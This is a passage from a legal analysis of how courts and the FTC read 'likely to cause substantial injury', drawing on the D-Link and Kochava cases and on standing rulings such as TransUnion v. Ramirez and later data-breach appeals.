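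The FTC might argue that it still deserves some deference because of the word "unfair". The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Congress had deliberately left the development of that word to the agency, and the judges quoted this in the stay. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency such discretion. But Congress wrote Section 5(n) to limit the FTC's discretion, and "likely to cause" is part of the limit. It would be odd to let the FTC decide how far a restriction on its own power extends. The agency has a better claim to deference once a court has settled what "likely" means and only has to decide whether a particular practice is unfair. Tjoflat noted in 2018 that courts give "some deference" to the FTC's judgment on that issue, under a Supreme Court decision issued two years after *Chevron*.

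The FTC has to rely on its arguments from history and purpose to defend its reading of "likely". It has connected likely injury with risk since its 1984 footnote in *Harvester*, and courts tend to give more weight to a reading that an agency has held for a long time. But the footnote is better evidence that a risk can count as injury than that a small risk can.

At least one court has accepted the FTC's reading. Meal (2024), in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, reports that the federal trial judge in *FTC v. Kochava* treated injury as "likely" if there was a "significant risk" of it. The judge ruled in February 2024, more than four months before *Loper Bright*, and again a year later. Meal thinks the judge misread the statute. The FTC brought the case in Idaho, where the Eleventh Circuit's decisions are not binding, so the judge was free to adopt a reading that the Eleventh Circuit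 had called unreasonable.

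## FTC v. D-Link: security flaws that no one was shown to have exploited

In January 2017, eight weeks after the Eleventh Circuit granted the LabMD stay, the FTC sued the Taiwanese company D-Link and its California subsidiary, D-Link Systems, over security flaws in their home routers and internet cameras. The FTC did not identify anyone who had broken into a device or any consumer who had lost anything, whereas in LabMD at least one outsider had obtained the patients' file. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim before trial because the FTC had not alleged facts showing that an injury was likely.

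### The devices and their flaws

The FTC made its allegations in the complaint that opened the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation et al* (2017). A router connects a home's computers and phones to the internet and blocks malicious traffic from outside. D-Link's cameras sent live video and sound over the internet so owners could watch an empty house or check on a young child.

The FTC alleged four main failures:

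- Some camera software had a login built into it that outsiders could use. In its announcement of the suit, the FTC gave the example of the user name "guest" with the password "guest".
- A flaw called "command injection" let a remote attacker take control of a router by sending it unauthorized commands.
- D-Link left a private key on a public website for about six months. The company used the key to sign its software, so a criminal who copied it could make malware look like a genuine D-Link program.
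- D-Link's mobile app stored users' passwords in readable text, although free software to protect them had existed since at least 2008.

According to the FTC, attackers could find vulnerable devices with a popular search engine that locates internet-connected equipment. They could then use a hacked router to send its owner to a fake banking site or to copy tax returns from an attached drive, and a hacked camera to watch a family at home or learn when the house was empty. In many cases the owner would have no reason to suspect an attack.

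The complaint had one count of unfairness and five of deception. The FTC's lawyers used the phrase "significant risk", the commissioners' test from LabMD, to describe the danger. They used "likely" only where they repeated the statute or made the formal charge. D-Link Systems (2017) pointed out in its reply brief that "likely" appeared in none of the factual paragraphs on which the unfairness count relied.

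### The vote to sue

The commissioners voted 2-1 to file the case, with Maureen Ohlhausen opposed. The FTC's announcement gave no reason for her vote, but she explained her general view in a speech four weeks later, as acting chairwoman. D-Link Systems quoted her as saying that the agency should concentrate on "objective, concrete harms such as monetary injury and unwarranted health and safety risks", and that "when the FTC has strayed from a focus on actual harm, it has struggled".

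Ohlhausen thought the FTC could sometimes act before anyone was injured. In the same speech she included consumers who are "likely to be injured" among those the agency should protect. The phrase about health and safety comes from the 1980 Unfairness Statement. She objected to what she called "speculative injury", in a passage that WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* quotes. A stranger watching a child through a hacked camera is a fairly concrete harm, so if she thought the D-Link case was speculative, it was presumably because nobody had shown that this was happening.

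### Judge Donato's order

Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on D-Link Systems' motion to dismiss on September 19, 2017 (*Order re Motion to Dismiss*). By then the FTC had agreed to drop the company's Taiwanese parent from the case.

Donato rejected the company's broadest arguments, holding that the FTC has authority over data security and does not have to write rules before it sues. D-Link Systems also argued that Section 5(n) covers only current practices, while the FTC had described past ones. Donato answered that the complaint's phrase "have failed" describes a continuing failure, just as "I have served as a federal judge since 2014" means that he was still a judge. He therefore did not have to decide whether the FTC could sue over a danger that a company had already removed.

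But Donato agreed with D-Link Systems about injury. The FTC had alleged no financial loss and no "actual incident where sensitive personal data was accessed or exposed". It had described what attackers "could" do, which he thought amounted to "a mere possibility of injury at best". He contrasted the case with *Wyndham*, where the FTC had alleged $10.6 million in fraud.

The FTC had argued that the likelihood of injury is a question of fact, which a judge shouldn't decide at the start of a case. That is normally true, but a complaint must first meet the plausibility standard set by the Supreme Court in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Judge Donato wrote that without concrete facts, it was "just as possible" that the devices were not likely to cause substantial harm.

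Donato probably used "just as possible" to say that the complaint didn't indicate how likely injury was, not to require that an injury be more than 50 percent probable. Even if the FTC had to show only a 10 percent chance of injury, allegations that fit a 1 percent chance as well as a 20 percent chance would not make a violation plausible. The order therefore fits several definitions of "likely", including the commissioners' significant risk, because a risk can't be shown to be significant if nothing indicates its size. Donato did not choose among the definitions or mention LabMD.

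The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor similarly argued that the commissioners in LabMD had a full trial record with expert testimony, while Donato had only a complaint, so the two decisions may differ more in procedure than in their view of the law. The blog expected unfairness claims to do better inside the agency than in federal court. On that view, D-Link is a warning to the FTC about how to write a complaint. The ruling on injury is a holding, because Donato dismissed the count for lack of facts about injury, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

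### The botnet reports

The FTC did allege that, according to press reports, attackers had compromised D-Link routers and cameras and made some of them part of botnets, which are networks of infected machines that a criminal controls. In its brief opposing dismissal, the FTC cited this allegation to support its claim that the company's devices "are already part of botnets".

D-Link Systems replied that the FTC had not said which reports it meant. The company said it knew of press reports about European botnets, but those involved products that other businesses made and sold in Europe. It said it knew of no report of a botnet in the United States that used the products it sold there.

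Donato did not discuss the botnets. He was right that the FTC had not identified an incident, since it gave no date, model or place. But at this stage he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and a press report that attackers have compromised a company's cameras is at least some evidence that they have. He should have explained why it was not enough. The omission makes the order a less clear precedent for cases in which nobody alleges exploitation.

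Even if a botnet had been confirmed, it would have been unclear who was injured. Davis Wright Tremaine's *IoT Vendors Beware* (2017) mentions 2016 attacks in which hackers reportedly used insecure household devices to flood other targets with traffic. The owner of a hijacked camera might notice nothing while people elsewhere lost access to a website. Section 5(n) refers to "consumers", not customers, so the FTC could argue that those people count. It didn't develop this argument in its complaint, which focused on people who owned the devices or were near them.

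### Six years without a known victim

The FTC told Donato that the devices had been flawed since 2011 and that it had investigated thoroughly before suing. He thought this made the lack of facts "all the more striking". Hogan Lovells' *Court Trims FTC Complaint Asserting Deception and Unfairness Claims* restates this as a claim about probability, describing the absence of harm as "all the more likely" because the flaws were so old. That goes a little further than Donato, who was surprised that the FTC had found so little but did not say that six years without known harm proved the devices safe.

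WilmerHale saw the same reasoning in Chappell's LabMD decision. The inference can be much stronger for D-Link than it was for LabMD, because there were thousands of devices and each one was a separate chance for something to go wrong. But it again depends on how many break-ins anyone would have heard about:

chance of no known break-in ≈ e^(−N × r × d)

Here *N* is the number of devices multiplied by the years of use, *r* is the yearly chance that someone breaks into a given device, and *d* is the share of break-ins that become known. If 10,000 vulnerable devices were in use for six years, *N* would be 60,000.

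- If every break-in became known, a yearly rate of just one in 20,000 would produce three known cases on average, and the chance of hearing of none would be about 5 percent. Silence would then be good evidence that the true rate was lower still.
- If only one break-in in a thousand became known, a yearly rate of 5 percent would give the same 5 percent chance of silence. That rate would mean about 3,000 break-ins over the six years.

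The same lack of reports is therefore consistent with almost no intrusions or with thousands. The FTC had reason to think *d* was small, since it alleged that many attacks would be covert. A parent would not know that someone was watching through the camera. A person who lost money through a fake banking site would notice the loss but probably blame the bank or a scam email, not the router. Donato did not mention this allegation either.

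Covert attacks explain why consumers had not complained, but they are a weaker excuse for the FTC's lack of evidence. The FTC could have bought the same models, connected them to the internet and recorded what happened, or asked some owners for permission to check their devices. It can also demand documents from a company before it sues, which a private plaintiff usually cannot do. Finding nothing after such a search would have been real evidence that the risk was low, but the six years show very little if the FTC did not look.

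The day after the FTC sued, D-Link's lawyers claimed in the Cause of Action Institute's *Another Midnight Power Grab* that there was no evidence of a single harmful breach in the company's thirty-year history. This claim has the same weakness, because its weight depends on whether anyone could have found such evidence.

### Paying for security that was not there

Donato suggested that the FTC might have had a better claim if it had tied the unfairness count to D-Link's security promises. He wrote that buying a device that is not reasonably secure, "let alone as secure as advertised", would probably be "in the ballpark of a 'substantial injury'", particularly when many people had bought one.

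Suppose a router with no security claims sells for $90, and buyers pay $100 for one described as having "the best possible encryption". If the claim is false, each buyer loses $10 at the sale. With 50,000 buyers, the total is $500,000, a small harm to many people of the kind the 1980 Statement recognized. Because the injury is complete at the sale, the FTC would not have to show that a hacker was likely to attack the routers.

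This theory is useful in a case with no known victim, and it could matter for AI developers' safety promises. But it changes what the FTC has to prove and what counts as the harm. The $10 loss is the same whether a flaw would let a stranger change the router's name or empty the owner's bank account. The theory also leaves out people who did not buy the product, though the FTC had alleged that the flaws endangered people who used someone else's router or came within view of someone else's camera.

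Tying the claim to promises would also have made the complaint harder to write. Donato held that the deception counts had to meet a stricter rule for allegations that resemble fraud, which requires details such as who said what and when. He left open whether the rule would apply to a new unfairness count, because that would depend on how the FTC worded it. A count based on false advertising would have been an obvious candidate for the stricter rule.

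His words "fails to be reasonably secure" also suggest that a broken promise might not be necessary. Taken literally, they would make every sale of an insecure product a completed injury, and the FTC would seldom need to show that anything worse was likely. TechFreedom raised a similar objection in LabMD. One sentence of dictum about a claim the FTC had not made is weak support for such a large change. The narrower theory, which requires a false promise, is easier to defend because the buyer did not get something they paid for.

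### What happened to the other counts

Three deception counts survived, covering D-Link Systems' published policy against "backdoors", its router advertising, and the security claims on its camera set-up screens. Donato dismissed the other two, which covered camera advertising and router set-up screens. Most of the exhibits for those counts had no dates. The one dated exhibit was a brochure with the word "SECURITY" printed at the bottom, and he thought no reasonable buyer would take that as a promise about hackers, since the product was a home security camera.

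He gave the FTC until October 20, 2017, to amend the dismissed counts. The agency seems not to have revived the unfairness claim. Swift (2018), in *D-Link, FTC headed to court in January over data security dispute*, described the coming trial as one about misleading security claims, and the FTC's case summary, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. D-Link Corporation and D-Link Systems, Inc*, describes the settlement the same way. Ohlhausen, who had voted against the suit, was running the agency when the deadline passed. The FTC also needed the unfairness count less by then, because it can prove deception without showing that anyone was injured or likely to be.

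In November 2018, Donato refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial (Atkins, 2018, *Long D-Link, FTC Briefs Make Judge Evoke 'Days Gone By'*). He was due to hear it without a jury in January 2019, but he said he would pause the case because of the federal government shutdown, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation et al*. The parties settled that July.

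The commissioners approved the settlement 5-0. According to the FTC's announcement, reposted by Dissent (2019) as *D-Link Agrees to Make Security Enhancements to Settle FTC Litigation*, D-Link Systems must run a comprehensive software security program and undergo an assessment every two years. One provision about the program does not apply if the company gives false or misleading information during an assessment. In a statement published in the Cause of Action Institute's *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*, the company stressed that the order does not find it liable and said it would continue its existing security program.

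So the FTC obtained an order about how D-Link secures its products, even though by the end the case was apparently only about what D-Link had said about them. For the company's future customers, this may be nearly as good as a win on unfairness. The FTC could not have obtained the order this way if D-Link had sold the same devices without making any promises.

### TRENDnet and ASUS

The FTC had already settled two cases over similar devices. In 2013 it settled with TRENDnet, a California company whose cameras people used for home security and to watch babies. In February 2016 it settled with ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, over flaws in its routers. CRN's *FTC Files Complaint Against D-Link Over Router, Camera Security Issues* reports that these flaws put hundreds of thousands of consumers at risk.

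Unlike the D-Link complaint, the complaints against TRENDnet and ASUS alleged that people had already exploited the security flaws. The FTC alleged that hackers had posted links to live video from nearly 700 TRENDnet cameras, and that intruders had reached more than 12,900 storage devices connected to ASUS routers. It therefore didn't have to rely in either case on a prediction that someone would eventually exploit the flaws.

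Because the companies settled, no court decided whether even these intrusions were substantial injuries, or whether the FTC could have sued before they happened. The Cause of Action Institute, which had also represented LabMD, complained that the FTC treats such settlements as a "common law" that other companies must follow, although each is a bargain with one company. The criticism is fair when it comes to the meaning of "likely". D-Link Systems argued that the FTC could cite no court that had found a practice unfair without actual harm, and had relied instead on *Philip Morris*, the 1973 razor-blade settlement. Citing TRENDnet and ASUS would not have answered that argument, because they were settlements too.

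### What the FTC could have alleged

The two settlements could still have helped as evidence of how often attackers exploit flaws like these. If 300,000 ASUS routers were vulnerable, intruders reached storage devices on about 4 percent of them. The FTC could have alleged that a similar rate was plausible for D-Link's routers because they had comparable flaws that attackers could find with the same kinds of tools. That would have given Donato a number to consider and a reason to believe it, though D-Link could have argued at trial that its devices were harder to find or less useful to a thief.

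Attack traffic would have been more direct evidence. An investigator can connect a decoy camera to the internet and record how many strangers try the password "guest" and how soon one gets in. If decoys of the same model were broken into within days, it would be hard to call a break-in a mere possibility. The FTC would still have had to link break-ins to harm, since an automated program that takes over a camera may never access the video. The FTC could also have named the press reports it was referring to and said which models they covered and whether D-Link sold those models in the United States.

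Suppose such evidence had shown that attackers hijacked 2 percent of 20,000 vulnerable cameras each year, or about 400 cameras. As in *Harvester*, each owner's risk would be low, but some owners would almost certainly be victims. Donato would then have had to decide whether injury must be likely for each owner or only for someone in the group. He could avoid that question because the FTC gave him no hijacking rate.

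D-Link Systems also complained that the FTC had not said how much the testing it wanted would cost, or how much it would cost to secure a private key. The FTC did allege that the software to protect app passwords was free. In the example above, a fix that cost $2 per camera would cost $40,000 in total. If it stopped all 400 takeovers in the first year, that would be $100 per takeover prevented. Figures like these would have strengthened the FTC's case on costs and benefits, but they alone would not have saved the unfairness count, because Donato dismissed it for lack of a likely injury.

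## FTC v. Kochava: selling location data that others could misuse

A federal judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint against the data broker Kochava because it alleged only that people could come to harm, the same mistake the agency had made against D-Link. This time the FTC added facts about how such harm happens, and the judge let the second complaint go ahead. He also accepted an argument that Ramirez had left open in LabMD, that exposing people to a significant risk is itself an injury.

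### What Kochava sold

Kochava, an Idaho company, combines phone location data from app developers and other suppliers and sells access to it. According to the FTC's August 2022 complaint, Kochava received about 94 billion coordinates a month from 35 million phones in daily use, or one record per phone roughly every fifteen minutes. Each record came with a mobile advertising ID, a code that the phone's operating system assigns and that stays the same unless the owner resets it. Anyone who plots a phone's records on a map can see where the phone is at night, even though the code does not contain a name.

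FTC staff examined a free sample of Kochava's data and found a phone that had been at a women's reproductive health clinic, at one residence at night, and at another address on at least three evenings in the same week.

The FTC argued that Kochava's sales of location data injured consumers in two ways. First, buyers could trace people to clinics or places of worship and then expose them to stigma, discrimination, violence or emotional distress, which the FTC called secondary harms. Second, the loss of privacy was itself an injury, as the commissioners had held in LabMD. The FTC wanted an injunction requiring Kochava to remove data about sensitive locations.

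### Harm that "could" happen

In a May 2023 *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the complaint but allowed the FTC to amend it. He accepted the first theory as a matter of law, writing that a company could substantially injure consumers by selling their location data and exposing them to a "significant risk" of concrete harm by others.

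Winmill objected that the FTC "has not attached any degree of probability to those risks". In a footnote he listed nineteen phrases from the complaint, such as "may be used" and "it is possible". He cited the D-Link dismissal as a similar case.

The FTC asked Judge Winmill to infer that injury was probable because the information was so sensitive. It cited an appeals court's remark that revealing someone's HIV status or sexual orientation may lead directly to injury or stigma. Winmill answered that the appeals court had assumed the facts were already tied to a particular person. A buyer of Kochava's data still had to find out whose phone it came from, and the FTC admitted that this took further steps.

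He also thought the loss of privacy was not severe enough. A phone at a cancer clinic might belong to a patient, a visiting relative or a pharmacist. Anyone standing in the street could lawfully watch the same person walk in. The FTC also had not indicated how many people buyers might identify.

Winmill quoted the Supreme Court's statement that there is no "probability requirement at the pleading stage". That statement is about whether a plaintiff's allegations are true, so it is consistent with his ruling, which faulted the FTC for alleging no probability of injury. The FTC did not have to show that its allegations were probably true, but they had to include an allegation that injury was likely.

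Kochava lost most of its other arguments. Judge Winmill refused to require that the company's conduct violate some existing law or policy. More than two years later, in *Corpay*, the Eleventh Circuit disavowed its own earlier remarks supporting such a requirement. Kochava also stressed the general benefits of location data, but the FTC wanted to block only the coordinates near sensitive places, so the company had to defend the value of that small part of the data.

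### What the FTC added

The FTC filed its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) that June. Kochava asked the court to dismiss the complaint and to sanction the FTC for filing it. Winmill ruled on the sanctions request in November, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), and repeated that an increased risk of secondary harm could itself be a substantial injury. In February 2024, he refused to dismiss the case, writing in the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that the new complaint "easily satisfies the liberal plausibility standard".

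| | Original complaint | Amended complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a phone's owner | Buyers needed outside information | Kochava sold names, addresses and phone numbers linked to the same codes |
| Location history for sale | The previous seven days | At least a year, accurate to within 10 meters |
| Other personal details | None that mattered to the ruling | Up to 300 details on each of more than 300 million people, and records of activity in more than 275,000 apps |
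| Who draws conclusions about people | The buyer | Kochava, which sold lists of groups such as expectant parents |
| Misuse | Possible | Had already happened with similar data |
| Ruling | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Allowed to proceed |

The app records made conclusions about people more reliable. A visit to a cancer clinic is ambiguous, but Winmill thought that daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination". The law firm ZwillGen noted that the FTC also alleged that Kochava sold the data without first putting privacy protections in place.

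Arnold & Porter's *Idaho District Court Unseals FTC’s Amended Complaint Against Kochava* (2023) describes two of the real cases the FTC cited. A Catholic priest had to resign because of location data collected from his phone. In 2018, the Massachusetts attorney general took action against a data broker that had used location data to target "abortion-minded women" with advertisements about alternatives to abortion.

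Kochava replied that none of these cases involved its own data. Winmill thought this missed the point, because harm from the sale of similar data made it more plausible that Kochava's sales would cause harm too. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) again cited these "specific instances" in explaining why the amended complaint had survived.

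Winmill also accepted the privacy theory, because Kochava was allegedly selling full profiles of millions of people rather than scattered facts that anyone could look up. But he was assuming that the allegations were true. Kochava denied that its customers could buy all the data or link one product to another. If Kochava was right, the most important allegation the FTC had added to its complaint was wrong.

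### What the new facts say about probability

The risk to one phone's owner depends on several steps:

risk of harm = chance that a buyer wants to target the owner × chance that the buyer can identify the owner × chance that the targeting does harm

Selling names raises the second of these chances, that a buyer can identify a device's owner. If a buyer with only coordinates could identify one owner in ten, and a buyer with Kochava's profiles could identify everyone, the profiles would make the risk ten times as high. The priest's case shows that the other two chances are not zero. The advertisements are weaker evidence of secondary harm, because an unwanted advertisement is less clearly a concrete injury than the loss of a job.

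None of this measures how often buyers want to target anyone, because there is no total to compare the two cases with. Winmill did not ask for one. In 2023 he had faulted the FTC for attaching no "degree of probability" to the risk, but in 2024 he accepted examples and a believable account of how the harm happens. That is probably the right standard at this stage of a case, because the FTC had not yet had a chance to obtain evidence about Kochava's customers, though it would have needed more at trial.

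The FTC alleged that Kochava had data on 125 million phones in use each month. Winmill did not say whether the risk had to be significant for each owner or only for owners as a group, so that question, which *Harvester* left open, remains unresolved.

### *Neovi* and the unverified checks

Winmill relied on *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010) to treat a risk as an injury. It was a bank fraud case decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran a website called Qchex that let people create checks and send them by post or email. A user needed little more than a name, an email address and the details of a bank account, and for most of that time Qchex did not verify that the account belonged to the user.

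Criminals used Qchex heavily. The company froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, an average of about $2,600 each and over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. Qchex eventually tried to verify accounts by making tiny deposits, but this did not cover emailed checks.

The $402 million is the total written on the checks, not the amount people lost. The trial court acknowledged that nobody could say exactly how many of the checks were fraudulent. But some people did lose money. One woman received a $4,000 check from a man she had met online, kept $1,000 as a gift and wired $3,000 to his supposed friend in Nigeria. When the check turned out to be worthless, she owed the $3,000 and her bank's fees. Other victims spent time and money getting their banks to repay them.

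McKeown held that the share of checks from frozen accounts was enough to prove substantial injury. She then added, quoting note 12 as it appears in *American Financial Services*, that a practice can also cause substantial injury "if it raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Her sentence about risk is dictum, since Qchex would have lost without it.

McKeown's ruling on causation was necessary to the result. Qchex argued that the fraudsters had caused the losses, and McKeown answered that the company had itself injured consumers by creating and delivering the checks. A business can be liable for helping other people's schemes if the injury is "a predictable consequence" of its actions. Winmill used this to reject Kochava's argument that any harm would come from unknown third parties. This was a sound use of the case, though Qchex's president had testified that the company expected fraud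 from the beginning, so the injury there was much easier to predict.

Winmill went further than McKeown had on risk. He wrote that a company can cause substantial injury "merely by creating" a significant risk of concrete harm. He added the word "merely" himself, and the court in *Neovi* did not have to decide whether a risk would be enough without the fraud.

### Is the risk itself an injury?

If a risk of harm is itself an injury, the injury in Kochava's case was complete when the company put the data on sale. TechFreedom objected in LabMD that treating risk as injury makes the words "likely to cause" redundant, and that objection applies here too.

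The FTC can answer that those words still cover a broker that plans to start selling location data next month. But "likely to cause substantial injury" would then include being likely to cause a *risk*. A 50 percent chance that the broker will create a 10 percent chance of harm could meet that standard, although the chance of actual harm is only 5 percent. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to allow this when it wrote Section 5(n) to limit the agency.

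The FTC can object that if a risk is never an injury, half of note 12 has no effect, even though the Senate committee said it wanted to codify the 1980 principles. After the first Kochava ruling, the law firm McGinnis Lochridge defended the view that a risk is not an injury. It argued that someone whose Social Security number has been stolen faces a risk of fraud but has not suffered a concrete harm "in the eyes of the law" until the fraud occurs. On this view, the FTC must allege that harm is likely in order to sue.

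A company can also argue that the phrase "likely to cause", which Congress added in 1994, covers the note's idea, subject to whatever probability "likely" requires. In LabMD, Ramirez also placed significant risks under "likely", but she set a lower threshold than a company would accept.

In practice Winmill applied Ramirez's test, and his reasoning fits the risk-as-injury theory less well than his wording suggests. He required the FTC to allege that secondary harms were "likely", and then wrote, "Put another way," that the FTC had not alleged a "significant risk". If the risk were itself the injury, he would have had no reason to ask whether later harm was likely.

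He also used Black's Law Dictionary to define an injury as an "actionable invasion of a legally protected interest". He cited medical privacy rules, the law on children's data and the tort of publicizing private facts to show at length that the law protects privacy, but he did not show that it protects people from being put in danger. Negligence law usually doesn't let people sue over a danger that never hurts them, so a risk fits his definition less easily than a loss of privacy does.

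The choice of theory would matter most for a grave harm with a low probability. Suppose a practice creates a 5 percent chance of many deaths, and a court decides that 5 percent is too low to be "likely". The FTC could still argue that the danger is itself a present injury because a 5 percent chance of many deaths is significant. That would let the agency avoid the statutory threshold by relabeling the same facts. Congress chose "likely to cause" for harms that have not happened yet. A court that takes those words seriously should reject the argument unless people have already lost something because of the exposure, such as their privacy or money spent protecting themselves.

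### The 2026 settlement

In July 2024 the FTC filed its *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which added Kochava's subsidiary Collective Data Solutions as a defendant. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the filing and described the data alleged in the complaint as detailed enough to reveal where identifiable people had been.

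The parties settled without a trial on whether buyers had misused Kochava's data. Bloomberg Law's *Kochava Inc. Settles Location Data Trade Practice Suit With FTC* (2026) reported a joint notice of settlement on February 27, and the FTC announced the terms in May. The commissioners approved them 2-0, according to Biometric Update's *FTC settlement targets sale of mobile location data linked to sensitive sites*.

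Winmill signed the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2026) on June 25. The companies neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. The order therefore adds nothing to the law on likely injury, and Winmill's earlier rulings remain a trial judge's decisions about what the FTC had alleged.

For ten years, the companies may not sell precise location data tied to medical facilities, religious organizations, places that teach or look after children, shelters, or military and federal law enforcement sites. They may use such data only to provide a service a consumer has requested and expressly agreed to. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out that agreement obtained through a manipulative interface does not count. The subsidiary must check its list of sensitive places every three months and confirm that people consented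 to the collection of the data it buys. The ban does not cover data used for security purposes or by federal agencies for national security.

Most of these are the kind of specific duties the Eleventh Circuit had found missing from the LabMD order. The companies must also run a general privacy program, with safeguards based on how much data is at risk, how sensitive it is, and "the likelihood that the risk could be realized". The FTC never estimated that likelihood in the complaints Winmill reviewed.

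## TransUnion v. Ramirez and private suits over stolen data

People whose data a company has lost can sue the company themselves, usually for negligence or breach of contract. Most have not suffered any fraud when they sue, so their cases also concern an injury that may never happen. But they first have to meet a constitutional requirement that the FTC does not face.

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", so a private plaintiff needs standing. She must have an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and actual or imminent. The defendant must have likely caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court, gave the example of a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a stranger in Hawaii can't, even if Congress passes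 a law allowing it. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the suit without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong.

### The letter in the desk drawer

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit bureaus. In 2002 it began selling an alert that warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. One was Sergio Ramirez. In 2011 a car salesman refused to sell him a Nissan, saying he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her name.

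Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, under a law that requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed on how many of these people's reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered:

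- For 1,853 people, it had sent out a report with the alert. The Supreme Court held that they had standing, because a business that tells others you may be a terrorist does much the same harm as someone who defames you.
- For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files. They had no standing to seek damages on this claim. Kavanaugh compared the alert to an insulting letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

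At the reduced rate, the people in the second group accounted for about $31 million of the $40 million.

They had argued that they were in danger because TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any time. Kavanaugh answered that in a suit for damages, a risk of future harm is not a concrete injury unless exposure to the risk itself causes some separate harm. A plaintiff seeking an injunction to prevent the harm can rely on the risk alone if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

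He illustrated this with a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if the driver hits her, but not if she gets home safely. Kavanaugh left open whether the fear of a known danger could itself be an injury. The 6,332 class members could not have claimed such an injury, because nothing showed that they knew about the alerts.

### Thousands of victims whom nobody could name

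Kavanaugh also held that the 6,332 class members had not shown enough risk in any case. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of four dissenters, pointed out that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in just seven months, and asked, "If 25 percent is insufficient, then, pray tell, what percentage is?" Kavanaugh did not specify a percentage. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

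The dissenters had a strong point about the numbers. The plaintiffs were claiming damages for 46 months, and the agreed figures covered only seven of them. Suppose each person faced the same 22.6 percent chance in every seven-month period. The chance that TransUnion sent out a given person's report at some point in the other 39 months is then:

1 − (1 − 0.226)^(39/7) ≈ 0.76

That would be about 4,800 of the 6,332. The real number was probably lower, since a larger share of this group would rarely apply for credit, but it is hard to believe it was zero. Kavanaugh called a similar argument "serious" but rejected it because the plaintiffs had to prove at trial whose reports had been sent out. Their lawyers could have contacted the class members and asked.

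His answer makes sense for damages, because each person who collects money must have an injury of their own. It is less helpful for Section 5(n). *Harvester* left open whether the FTC has to show only that a practice will probably hurt someone in a large group. If that is enough, the FTC could use an estimate of 4,800 unnamed victims, even though the estimate did not help the plaintiffs.

Thomas added in a footnote that TransUnion's victory might backfire. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, so plaintiffs like the 6,332 could sue there.

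### Stolen data in three appeals courts

Judges in data breach cases had been arguing about risk for years before *TransUnion*, mostly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" was not enough. He listed five things that would all have to happen before the government intercepted a plaintiff's call. If each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. He also wrote that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. But in footnote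 5 he acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

The appeals courts have tried to work out when stolen data creates a substantial risk. As WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2024) explains, federal courts have used three factors that the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, first summarized in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021):

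1. whether someone took the data deliberately
2. whether anyone has already misused some of it
3. whether the data is sensitive enough to expose people to identity theft

None of the three is strictly necessary. The decisions below show how they work.

| | *Tsao* (Eleventh Circuit, 2021) | *Clemens* (Third Circuit, 2022) | *Bohnak* (Second Circuit, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payment card details | Social Security, bank and passport numbers, among others | Names and Social Security numbers |
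| How it got out | A hacker exploited a restaurant chain's payment system | Hackers stole it and demanded a ransom | A targeted hack |
| Misuse so far | None alleged | The hackers had posted it on the dark web | None alleged |
| Standing | No | Yes | Yes |

*Tsao v. Captiva* began with a breach at PDQ, a fast-food chain. Proskauer's *Circuit Split Deepens as Eleventh Circuit Rejects Risk of Identity Theft Theory* reports that the breach may have exposed cards used over about eleven months. According to Justia's *I Tan Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners, LLC* (2021), the court held that evidence of "a mere data breach" does not establish standing by itself. The customer who sued had taken steps to protect himself, but JD Supra notes that the court would not let him "manufacture" standing that way, to use Alito's word from *Clapper*. The Eleventh Circuit decided the case four months before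 *TransUnion*, so it did not rely on that case's distinction between damages and injunctions.

The plaintiff in the Third Circuit's *Clemens v. ExecuPharm Inc* (2022) had a much stronger case. Jennifer Clemens had worked for a drug company's subsidiary. A criminal group called CLOP tricked its way into the company's servers, took employees' records and threatened to release them. It then put nearly 123,000 files on the dark web, where people sell stolen data. The company itself warned employees about fraud. Clemens moved her account to a new bank and paid $39.99 a month to monitor her family's credit.

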